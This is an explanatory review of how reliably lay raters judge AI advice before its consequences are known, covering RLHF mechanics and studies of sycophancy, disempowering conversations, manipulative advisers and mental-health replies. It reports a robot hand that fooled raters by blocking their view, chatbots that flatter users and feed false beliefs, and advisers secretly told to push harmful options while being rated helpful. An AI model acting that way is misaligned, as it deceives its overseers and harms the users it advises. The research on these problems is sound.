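# How reliable lay people are as judges of AI outputs whose consequences they cannot foresee

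## What does a person who rates an AI response have to predict?

Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word in a very large body of writing. They then train the models to act as assistants, partly by having people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Researchers call these choices, along with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users click, preference feedback. Much of it comes from lay raters, people with no professional training in the subject, who usually judge an output before anyone has acted on it. This hardly matters for a spelling correction, but the worth of advice depends on what happens afterwards, so the rater has to guess how it will turn out.

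For example, a woman who has not spoken to her brother for six years might ask a chatbot to write him a message, and get two drafts. Draft A is four paragraphs long. It goes back over their quarrel, apologises for her part in it and proposes lunch. Draft B wishes him a happy birthday in two lines and asks for nothing. A paid annotator who will never meet either of them compares the drafts and picks A because it seems warmer and fuller. The woman likes A too, presses thumbs-up and sends it. A month later she wishes she had sent B, because her brother has not answered and has complained to their mother that his sister is stirring up the old quarrel.

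An annotator who chooses between responses A and B and a user who gives A a thumbs-up are both making foresight judgements, which are ratings people give before they know the consequences. The user's opinion a month later is a hindsight judgement. It is still incomplete, because she has learned how A went but will never learn how B would have gone.

### Who does the rating

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), professional workers now produce the preference data for the most popular models, and developers usually buy the data from specialist vendors. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks. One comparison by a person costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one by an AI model costs less than a cent. Developers therefore get much of their feedback from AI models, though these have not replaced people.

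Small groups of people rated responses for the early chatbots. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). At Anthropic, the developer of Claude, roughly 20 crowdworkers at one stage produced about 80% of the data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

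Users also rate responses, unpaid and often without much thought. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a new model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and their usage. In April 2025 it also used the thumbs ratings to train an update, which it withdrew within days. Volunteers vote on public websites such as LMArena, where a visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. These votes help rank the models on a public leaderboard. Developers also consult experts, including in-house testers who spend time with each new model before its release.

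*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) points out that human judgements underlie not just training but also the filters that screen a chatbot's output, the benchmarks that compare models, and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to draw harmful answers out of a model.

### From a choice to a trained model

Developers usually use ratings to shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They have a model that already follows instructions write several answers to the same prompt, and raters compare the answers. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which saves effort because ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. When several people rate the same answers, developers may first merge their choices, for instance by majority vote.

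Next they fit a reward model, typically a language model altered so that it puts out a single number for an answer. The numbers get their meaning from the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for drafts A and B. If the scores are 2 and 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73 raters in 100 would pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives 95.

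Developers fit the scores by penalising the reward model more when it gave a lower probability to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave draft A a probability of 0.73 and draft B a probability of 0.27, the penalty is −log(0.73), or about 0.31, when the rater picks A, and −log(0.27), or about 1.31, when the rater picks B. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, the total penalty is smallest when the scores match how often people choose one kind of answer over another.

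In the last step, optimisation, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually lower the score when the language model drifts far from its starting version, which keeps it from learning to produce nonsense that scores highly. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

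The brother's reply does not affect the score a reward model gives an answer. The score represents the chance that raters will prefer that answer, and a good reward model estimates this chance accurately. The Anthropic paper found that its model's predictions closely matched people's actual choices for helpfulness. The score therefore also leaves out whatever the raters failed to foresee.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers increasingly train on the result of the check. No program can check a message to an estranged brother, so training for that kind of task still has to rely mostly on preferences.

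### The forecast inside "helpful" and "harmless"

Developers mostly ask raters to judge whether a response is helpful and harmless, and both qualities depend on what happens after the response is used. OpenAI first had labelers mark InstructGPT outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because, according to the InstructGPT paper, it "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". A toxic sentence does harm in a customer-service chatbot but may do good as training material for a toxicity filter, and the labelers saw only the sentence. OpenAI switched to narrower questions that a reader can mostly answer from the text alone, such as whether an output contains violent content or denigrates a protected group. However, one label on its list, "gives harmful advice", still required labelers to guess what would happen to someone who followed the advice.

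The forecast is harder to spot in "helpful". Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about the word. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's later account of what it wants from its models, is more explicit. It divides helpfulness into several parts, among them the user's immediate desires, the final goals behind the request, and wellbeing, which includes "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". The sister's immediate desire is a message she can send, and any annotator can see whether a draft is one. Her final goal is presumably to have her brother back, and nobody can tell from the text whether draft A serves that goal or leaves her better off.

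Written instructions can reduce how much a rater has to predict. Under the guideline in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), raters judge helpfulness by the quality, clarity and completeness of the information and leave possible harm aside. This is easier, and people probably do it more consistently. But a clear and complete draft can still have disastrous results, and a rater who follows the guideline will rate it highly. Raters must also judge how effectively the response solves the problem, which is still unknown in the sister's case.

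### Four reasons why a consequence is out of sight

The rater lacks some facts that already exist when they decide. For example, the brother may have told the whole family to leave him alone. The annotator cannot know this, and the sister may know it but have left it out of her request. Researchers call this condition partial observability, which means that the rater sees only part of what the AI did or of the situation it acted in. The standard example is a robot hand that researchers trained with human ratings to grasp an object. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the hand learned to place itself between the raters' viewpoint and the object, which on a flat image looked the same as reaching for it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) attributes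 the error to a false belief. Some evaluators rewarded the hand because they thought it was holding the ball, a mistake that a second camera would have corrected.

Delay is a separate problem because the annotator compares the drafts before the brother has read them, so there is no reaction to observe. More background would improve the annotator's guess about his reaction but would not make it certain.

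The value of a response also depends on what the user does with it. She may send draft A as it stands, cut the paragraph about the quarrel, or lose her nerve and send nothing, and the draft's value differs in each case. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this dependence and defines an output's value by the consequences of the user's decisions. The output can also influence both the decision and the rating. If the chatbot adds that her brother will surely be glad to hear from her, she is more likely to send the message and to press thumbs-up, whether or not the assurance has any basis. *RLHS* therefore defines the value a person expects separately from the value that results.

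The message also affects people who don't rate it, in this case the brother and the mother. Asking the sister again after a month solves the problem of delay, but her second rating still reflects only her own opinion. If the message had made her feel better and her brother worse, she might have rated it excellent.

Failing to foresee a consequence is different from failing to check something that anyone could check now. Suppose draft A recommends a family mediation service and links to a page that does not exist. The annotator could find that out in five seconds. The Anthropic paper reports that crowdworkers often preferred answers with dead links, although the researchers had told them that lying is not helpful. The researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking, however. With more time, better pay or a tool that tests links, annotators would catch such errors, but they still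 would not know how the brother will take the message.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues drew a related distinction between tractable problems with RLHF, which better practice within RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which would need another method. They classed lapses of attention and care as tractable, along with partial observability, which fits the example of the robot hand better than that of the brother. They classed two limits of human judgement as fundamental. People evaluate difficult work poorly even with full information and plenty of time. In one study the paper cites, evaluators with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. People can also be misled, so training on their approval rewards a model for misleading them.

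The survey describes its distinction as soft. The line between what a rater can check and what they cannot foresee is not sharp either, because a rater with 30 seconds per item effectively cannot see the evidence.

### Agreement and accuracy

One common test of ratings is inter-rater reliability, or how much different people agree about the same outputs. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review that found no agreement statistics in most of the major RLHF papers. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who had not taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of comparisons.

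Validity is a separate property, the extent to which a rating tracks what it should measure, which here is the good or harm that follows. Suppose nine of ten annotators prefer draft A, but the brother still does not answer. Of the 45 possible pairs of annotators, 36 agree, a rate of 80%, which is higher than any of the figures above. The nine agreed because they read the same warm text and lacked the same facts. A hundred more annotators in their position would have increased confidence in the result without adding information. Low agreement is more informative, because if the annotators split evenly, half of them must be wrong about which draft will work better.

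When a response's consequence is hidden from all raters in the same way, they have no reason to err in different directions, and Casper and colleagues warn that annotators' mistakes can be correlated. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias. That may well hold for tone and style, but it is a poor guide in these cases.

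A rater can be consistent without judging the quality that developers want to measure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Someone who reads it as "supportive" will choose the more supportive draft today and again next week, so repeating the test won't reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish what a rating measures before they work out how to combine ratings. Inconsistency also matters, since leaving out the most inconsistent annotators in their experiments reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But consistency alone doesn't show that the remaining annotators are judging the intended quality.

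Whether agreement among raters is the right test depends on their role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgement to new cases, supplying evidence, and exercising some authority of their own as a representative sample of the public. Agreement is a suitable test when there is one answer to find, either the designers' view or a fact about the world, but not when the annotators represent a population that holds different views. If half of them find the tone of draft A cloying, the split may accurately reflect how people differ. Whether the draft will bring the brother back, however, is a question of fact. For such questions Coyne would choose raters for what they know, and the rater who knew most about the brother, his sister, picked A.

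## Do ratings given at once match how the advice turns out?

Ideally, researchers would check whether ratings of advice are valid by following the raters for months to see how the advice turned out. This is slow and expensive, so most studies use something they can measure sooner, such as regret the user types later in the same conversation, the quality of a finished piece of work, or a donation of real money. Other researchers invent the decision themselves, so that they know in advance which option is worse. These measures cover only part of what people mean when they say that advice turned out well.

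### Thumbs-up and regret in real conversations

The largest comparison uses conversations that people had with Claude for their own purposes. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for conversations that might lead users to believe something false, to adopt value judgements that were not their own, or to act against their own values. In some, Claude told users who thought they were under surveillance that ordinary glitches and coincidences proved it. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic", or wrote every message in a courtship and advised waiting three to four hours before sending the next.

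To protect privacy, a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the conversations on a four-step scale from none to severe. On a test set, over 95% of its grades were within one step of a person's grade, which is a lenient standard on so short a scale. Of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to create false beliefs, and severe cases involving values or actions were rarer still. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development.

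Sharma and colleagues took the ratings from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which the user had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up among the conversations that Claude had flagged with the share among all rated conversations. They also looked for signs that the potential had been realized, such as a user who reported acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

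| What the conversation could distort | Thumbs-up where the potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | above average | above average |
| Value judgements | above average | well below average |
| Actions | above average | well below average |

The middle column does not yet show that users approve of bad advice, because the grade measures only what could go wrong. If the sister in the earlier example lets Claude handle all her correspondence with her brother, the conversation may be graded as a potential distortion of her actions even if he replies the same day and they have lunch, in which case her thumbs-up would be deserved.

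The right-hand column is more informative, though it covers few cases. In the December sample, about one conversation in 5,500 showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, and about one in 2,100 showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief. Users who had sent messages written by Claude to partners, relatives or people they were courting later wrote "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". Other users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories. Some of them ended relationships or filed documents as a result, but most of the group expressed no regret.

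This difference probably explains the ratings. A woman whose brother has blocked her number knows something went wrong, but a man who wrongly believes his neighbours are following him gets no such signal and might press thumbs-up again a year later. Waiting for a hindsight judgement therefore helps only if the user can recognise the consequence.

However, the method itself partly explains the low ratings for regretted actions. The grader often identified these actions from the user's expressions of regret, and a person who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result shows that users' ratings match their comments, but the study has no separate measure of harm. It also misses people who never came back to complain. If the sister presses thumbs-up on the first day and never returns, she is counted as a satisfied user, whatever her brother does.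 Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their counts of actual harm as a likely lower bound.

Each user rated only their own conversation, and rated it as a whole, so nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer to the same question. People who ask Claude for moral verdicts may be easier to please than people who ask it for other things, or fonder of it. The pattern held in every subject area, so the higher ratings do not simply reflect a difference between subjects such as relationships and programming. But users also choose whether to rate at all, and those who do may not be typical. The rated conversations included some cases of distorted value judgements that had come true, while the much larger December sample had none.

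### A reward model that did not mind

If users like such answers, a reward model trained on human preferences might score them highly too. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a reward model that Anthropic had trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. A larger N gives the reward model more answers to choose from, so the selected answers show more clearly which qualities it rewards.

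Suppose half of a model's answers to some prompt are disempowering, the paper's term for answers that push the user in one of these three directions. A reward model that neither favors nor avoids such answers will pick one half the time, however large N is. A reward model that avoids them whenever possible will pick one only when all N answers are disempowering, which for N = 4 happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). One that picks a disempowering answer whenever at least one of the four is available will do so about 94% of the time.

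The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 most likely to draw one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which of them were disempowering. With the real reward model, the share of disempowering answers changed little as N rose, much as with the indifferent model in the example.

This result is better than the thumbs data might suggest, since the reward model had not learned a strong preference for such answers. But it did not filter them out either, although its training covered honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the test is little guide to how often the problem arises in ordinary use. The judging was also noisy, as Claude sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference and sometimes cleared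 an answer merely because it added a phrase such as "but you know best".

### Advisers with a hidden aim

In real conversations, nobody knows for certain which advice was best. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* by inventing the decisions. Each of their 233 participants considered three situations, either about money, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about feelings, such as what to do after a fight with a close friend. Every situation had four options. The researchers designed one to be the best and gave the others deliberate flaws. A product might not exist or might tie the buyer to a subscription, and a way of coping might mean avoiding the problem or blaming oneself.

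Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser and rated them again. One group had a neutral adviser, which tried to benefit them. A second group had a misaligned adviser, with secret instructions to promote one of the worse options. A third had a misaligned adviser that could also use a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which summarises the final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports that the secret instructions offered the adviser 100 points if the user settled on the option it was promoting, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one.

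In the preprint's results, participants switched to a harmful option in 61% of the financial cases after talking to the plain misaligned adviser, compared with 28% after talking to the neutral one (the abstract gives 36% for the neutral adviser). In the emotional cases, the figures were 42% and 13%. The psychological tactics made little difference to how often people switched. In the final version, the largest effect of misalignment was 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

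Most participants still called the misaligned advisers helpful. According to Nonalgorithmic, the shares in the final version were 86.8% in the financial cases and 86.5% in the emotional cases for the plain misaligned adviser, compared with 97.5% and 87.2% for the neutral adviser.

When a user calls an adviser helpful, that is weak evidence that the adviser is neutral rather than misaligned. Suppose a company runs equal numbers of neutral advisers and plain misaligned ones, and a user with a financial decision calls one of them helpful. The probability that this adviser is neutral is 97.5 / (97.5 + 86.8), or 53%. In the emotional cases it is 50.2%, almost the same as if the user had given no rating. If a user does not call a financial adviser helpful, the probability that the adviser is misaligned rises to 84%, but few users withheld their approval.

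Participants' comments sometimes revealed more than their ratings. In the financial cases, 13% of those with the plain misaligned adviser and 29% of those whose adviser had the psychological tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked about one. Nobody said this of the neutral adviser. In the emotional cases, such remarks were rarer, and their frequency did not differ reliably between advisers.

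These percentages come from small groups. The participants were split across two kinds of decision and three kinds of adviser, which left about 39 people in each group, so a gap of ten percentage points amounts to about four people. The decisions were also hypothetical. Participants who chose the product that does not exist never experienced the result, and people spending their own money might check more carefully. The researchers designed some of the products to be worse options, but in the emotional cases they relied on their own judgement of which options were worse. Venting to a friend, for example, may be a poor strategy in general but still be what a particular person needs at the time.

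### Advisers that agree

Commercial chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with or flatter users even when this makes their answers less accurate or their advice worse, although they do not normally have secret instructions to harm users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how sycophancy affects people in the middle of a quarrel. The final version of the paper reports three experiments with 2,405 participants.

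In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, those with the endorsing chatbot rated the quality of its answers about half a point higher, and their own willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship about half a point lower. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

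In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, whose users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a single reply. Willingness to make amends was 28% lower with an endorsing reply in one experiment and 21% lower in the other, compared with 10% lower in the live conversations. Cheng and colleagues also looked at messages that participants wrote to the other person. Three quarters of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received endorsement.

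Whether the ratings were mistaken depends on whether apologising would have been better. For the Reddit disputes, there is at least a crowd's verdict that it would have been. The live conversations have no such verdict, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured what people intended to do rather than what happened afterwards. The sister's draft A contained an apology but made matters worse, and a chatbot that encouraged that apology would still have scored well on willingness to repair.

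Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may be due to disapproval prompting people to apologise, rather than endorsement putting them off. They compared endorsement with disapproval because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several points of view without taking sides. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people each had a single conversation with a chatbot about a conflict. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other person's side. This does not contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding, because blame and willingness to apologise are different measures.

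Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, except for a control group that used none. Compared with the neutral group, those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more determined to follow the advice. Over the same period, they reported less satisfaction with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

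The difference is small, on a measure the researchers had labelled exploratory in advance, and participants spent no less time with others. It also doesn't show whether any particular piece of advice worked. It does show that a user can be pleased with every session while something outside the sessions gets slightly worse, which a thumbs-up at the end of each conversation would not detect. The researchers attribute the decline to participants comparing the people in their lives with the sycophantic chatbot, which made them feel nearly as well understood as those people did. The chatbot had this effect even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

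Even when people can compare chatbots directly, many still choose one that agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants talk briefly with all three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and pick the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Participants who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

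So raters do not necessarily confuse agreement with information. In another experiment by the same group, 391 people rated a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot on several kinds of support. The sycophantic one scored clearly higher for emotional support and for making people feel valued, but the two did not differ significantly on practical advice or new perspectives. A single question about which chatbot someone prefers mixes these qualities, and Ghafouri and colleagues' warning that "helpful" means different things to different annotators also applies here. Asking about each quality separately helps to distinguish them, but people can sincerely find advice informative even when it is bad.

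Braden Hall and William Hart found a similar division in a 2026 experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior*, which Lee (2026) describes in Korean in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Their 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts further. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Participants reported their own learning, so this is mostly a comparison between two immediate judgements, and the longer replies may show deeper thought or just the need to defend oneself. But it suggests that a developer who asked users "Did you enjoy this?" would choose a different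 chatbot from one who asked "Did you learn anything?"

### Help that feels like hard work

People can disagree about what counts as a good outcome in the sycophancy experiments. Written work is easier to assess, and there too the more useful assistant can get the lower rating. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people each wrote two professional briefs with the help of an AI model. For the first brief, about half of them used an ordinary chat window beside a document. The rest used a version that asked them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before it produced a draft. The AI generated these questions to suit each request.

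The group that had to answer these questions wrote briefs that were more actionable, better organised and more clearly framed for the task, but they rated the AI as less helpful and found the work more demanding. Everyone used the ordinary version for the second brief, and this group still wrote better. By then they had learned to give the AI clearer goals. When the researchers tested everyone about three days later, they also found some evidence that this group remembered more of the topics they had written about.

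Here the measure of success is independent of the user's rating, unlike an expression of regret, and it gives the opposite result. Users immediately feel the drawback of an assistant that asks questions first. The benefit is harder to notice, because each participant used only one version for the first brief and could not see what they would have written with the other. A paid annotator comparing two finished briefs might well pick the better one. However, the study measured only the quality of the text and did not test how well the briefs served anyone who had to act on them. Kewenig and colleagues also did not register their analysis plan in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings than in the experiments on sycophancy.

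A low rating of a productive assistant can reflect a preference about how to work rather than an error. In *Human–AI collaboration*, people worked with AI partners on a team task, and a partner's productivity did not strongly predict whether people liked working with it. They preferred partners that took account of their intentions and left them something meaningful to do, and they disliked falling far behind. If someone gives up a little output in order to contribute, a measure of output alone would wrongly count that choice as bad judgement.

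### High ratings with and without an effect

So far the higher-rated AI has tended to do worse on some other measure, but Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a large difference in ratings and no detectable difference in behaviour. They entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won, so the answers could cost people money. Before deciding, some talked to ChatGPT-5.5, some to another participant acting as an adviser, and some to nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

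Participants rated ChatGPT above the human advisers for rationality, trustworthiness, and how convincing and how good the advice was. The average ratings differed by about 0.9 standard deviations or slightly more, a large gap by the usual conventions in psychology. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

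A result that isn't significant can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one, so the researchers also calculated how likely the donations were under each explanation. The donations were 5.2 times as likely under the assumption that ChatGPT and human advice had the same effect as under the assumption that their effects differed. For ChatGPT compared with no advice, the ratio was only 2.4, so it remains possible that talking to ChatGPT made people slightly less generous.

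The transcripts may explain why the ratings did not match the donations. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote 65. It gave more facts about the charity and was much more likely to explain its reasoning. It also affirmed the participant's actions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. But when they named a sum, ChatGPT and the human advisers recommended almost the same amount, about £36. When asked outside these conversations what it would do itself, ChatGPT gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 trials, so it seems to have adapted its advice to the participants.

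There is no correct amount to give to charity, so the unchanged donations do not show that participants rated ChatGPT too highly. They may have been right that it explained the choice better, but they could not infer from the quality of the explanation how much it would change what they did. Participants also considered advisers less manipulative the more those advisers agreed with them, equally so whether the advisers were human or AI. This helps explain how participants in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues could continue to think well of a misaligned adviser.

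People's high opinion of ChatGPT does not seem to come from a general belief that AI gives better advice. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that an AI-written reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants rated the same text higher when they thought a person had written it, but the label did not significantly affect how much the reply changed their view of the dispute.

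In another experiment with real money, high ratings did go with a change in behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, in an experiment where participants could give away some of a £1 bonus. People gave about 15 pence more after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser. They also thought the AI made stronger arguments, taught them more, and was more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. The paper cautions that higher ratings on every question may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. If so, people rated the AI highly partly because it had already changed their minds.

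The fundraising AI was competing to bring in donations, whereas Maier and colleagues told theirs only that a user would ask for advice and that it should stay on the topic. In both experiments, people rated the AI above the human alternative. A developer could not have used the ratings to work out which of the two systems was changing people's decisions. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the ratings would also have been little help in judging whether the change was for the better.

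### Predicting events and predicting feelings

A person who judges advice in advance may be predicting both what will happen and how they will feel about it. Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. People are usually right about whether an event will please or upset them, but they tend to overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last, an error known as the impact bias. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked junior academics how happy they would be in the years after winning or failing to win a permanent post. They expected failure to make them unhappy for years, but academics who had actually failed reported being about as happy as those who had succeeded.

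Wilson and Gilbert attribute this bias mainly to people concentrating on the event and forgetting everything else that will occupy them, and to their underestimating how well they will come to terms with a disappointment. Linda Levine and other psychologists have argued that part of the bias comes from how researchers ask the question. People predict how they will feel about the event, but researchers later ask how they feel in general, when the event may be far from their minds.

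This research suggests that the sister is right to expect that a reply from her brother would please her and that silence would hurt. She may overestimate how much either will matter to her a month later, which could make her too eager or too afraid to write. The research does not explain why she chose draft A over draft B. She based that choice on a guess about how her brother would react, and knowing her own feelings perfectly would not have improved it.

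A thumbs-up doesn't show which of these predictions the rater made, or whether the rater simply enjoyed the conversation. Researchers could find out by asking for an explicit forecast and scoring it later. A rater might give an 80% chance that the brother will answer draft A within a month. One common score, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a reply as 1 and silence as 0. If he stays silent, the rater's penalty is 0.8², or 0.64, and if he answers, it is 0.2², or 0.04. A rater who always says 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 every time.

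A score below 0.25 would not be enough to show that raters can tell a promising draft from an unpromising one. If only one in five such messages gets an answer, a person who says 20% every time without reading any of them will average 0.16, so raters would have to score lower than that. The researchers would also have to choose at random which draft to send, since otherwise they would learn only about the drafts that people already favoured.

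Where such scores are missing, researchers who know which advice is good can still test the narrower question of whether people rate it above bad advice, as Sabour and colleagues did. Liang and colleagues asked people to rate a simulated shopping adviser again once they knew the result, which gave a hindsight judgement to compare with the first. Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to collecting forecasts. They had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then asked them how a conversation about it with a particular friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood. Researchers could test such expectations by comparing them with the conversations that followed.

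## Can lay raters or clinicians tell which mental-health responses will help?

Suppose a student tells a chatbot the night before a class talk that he dreads giving it and is thinking of calling in sick. Reply A assures him that his health comes first and that everybody misses a class now and then. Reply B also sympathises, but suggests that he go in and try to get through the first two minutes. Reply A will probably feel kinder that night, but most therapists would expect reply B to help him more over the term, because avoiding a feared situation tends to prolong the fear.

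Nobody can observe that difference when rating a reply. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, interviewed three psychiatrists who had rated several hundred chatbot replies to mental-health messages. One said reassurance "might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years". Another pointed out that the same reply could suit one patient and harm the next, and that each rater had to imagine who was receiving it. For example, reply A may well be the better one if the student has slept three hours a night since his father's funeral.

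The person judging the reply may also be unwell. Depression can make every suggestion look pointless, and someone in a manic phase may be delighted with a chatbot that encourages a reckless plan. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that had led them into false beliefs.

Even a researcher who waits for months has no objective test. "There's no blood test for a good response," one of the psychiatrists said. Trials mostly use self-report questionnaires. Because these ask how often people have felt lonely or hopeless lately, and not whether they liked the chatbot, researchers can compare how people feel with how much they liked the chatbot.

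### Liking an answer to someone else's question

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a website where licensed therapists answer questions from the public. They paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. 150 lay participants and 23 licensed therapists each rated both answers to three of the questions, without being told that AI had written any of them. Both groups found the AI answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive, but 74% of participants said they would prefer a human therapist if they needed support themselves.

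The two results are compatible, because the ratings covered little of what people want from a therapist. Participants rated how far they agreed that an answer was clear, answered the question, was encouraging and was respectful, and that they liked it overall. A reader can judge all of this from the text. Reply A to the student could get full marks on every item even if it left him no better off a month later. Participants were also judging answers to a stranger's problem. Wang and colleagues say they do not know how the ratings would translate into results in a clinic.

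Ratings of the same answer can also depend on who the reader thinks wrote it. Brandtzaeg and Skjuve (2026), in *AI aversion?*, showed 440 Norwegians aged 17 to 21 questions that young people had sent to a public help service, each with one answer from a health professional and one from ChatGPT. Among the participants who saw no author labels, about half the total, 39% recommended ChatGPT's answers, 27% the professionals' and 34% both. But among those who saw labels, 24% recommended ChatGPT's answers and 46% the professionals'.

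The reversal was weaker in the ratings than in the recommendations. Participants rated answers on whether they were relevant, clear and useful, and whether they made the person asking feel "seen and heard". Without labels, participants scored ChatGPT higher on all four. With labels, they scored the professionals reliably higher only on the last. ChatGPT's lead in the unlabelled recommendations could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the professionals' lead in the labelled ones almost certainly was not.

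Raters may have good reason to change their preference when told who wrote a reply. Feeling heard may depend on knowing that a person is listening, so a teenager may get more comfort from the same sentence if they know a nurse wrote it. If so, ratings from people who do not know the author are a poor guide to how a reply will affect chatbot users, who know that a chatbot wrote it. The survey also left out questions about suicide, eating disorders and sexual abuse to protect participants, so it does not cover the cases where a bad answer could do the most damage.

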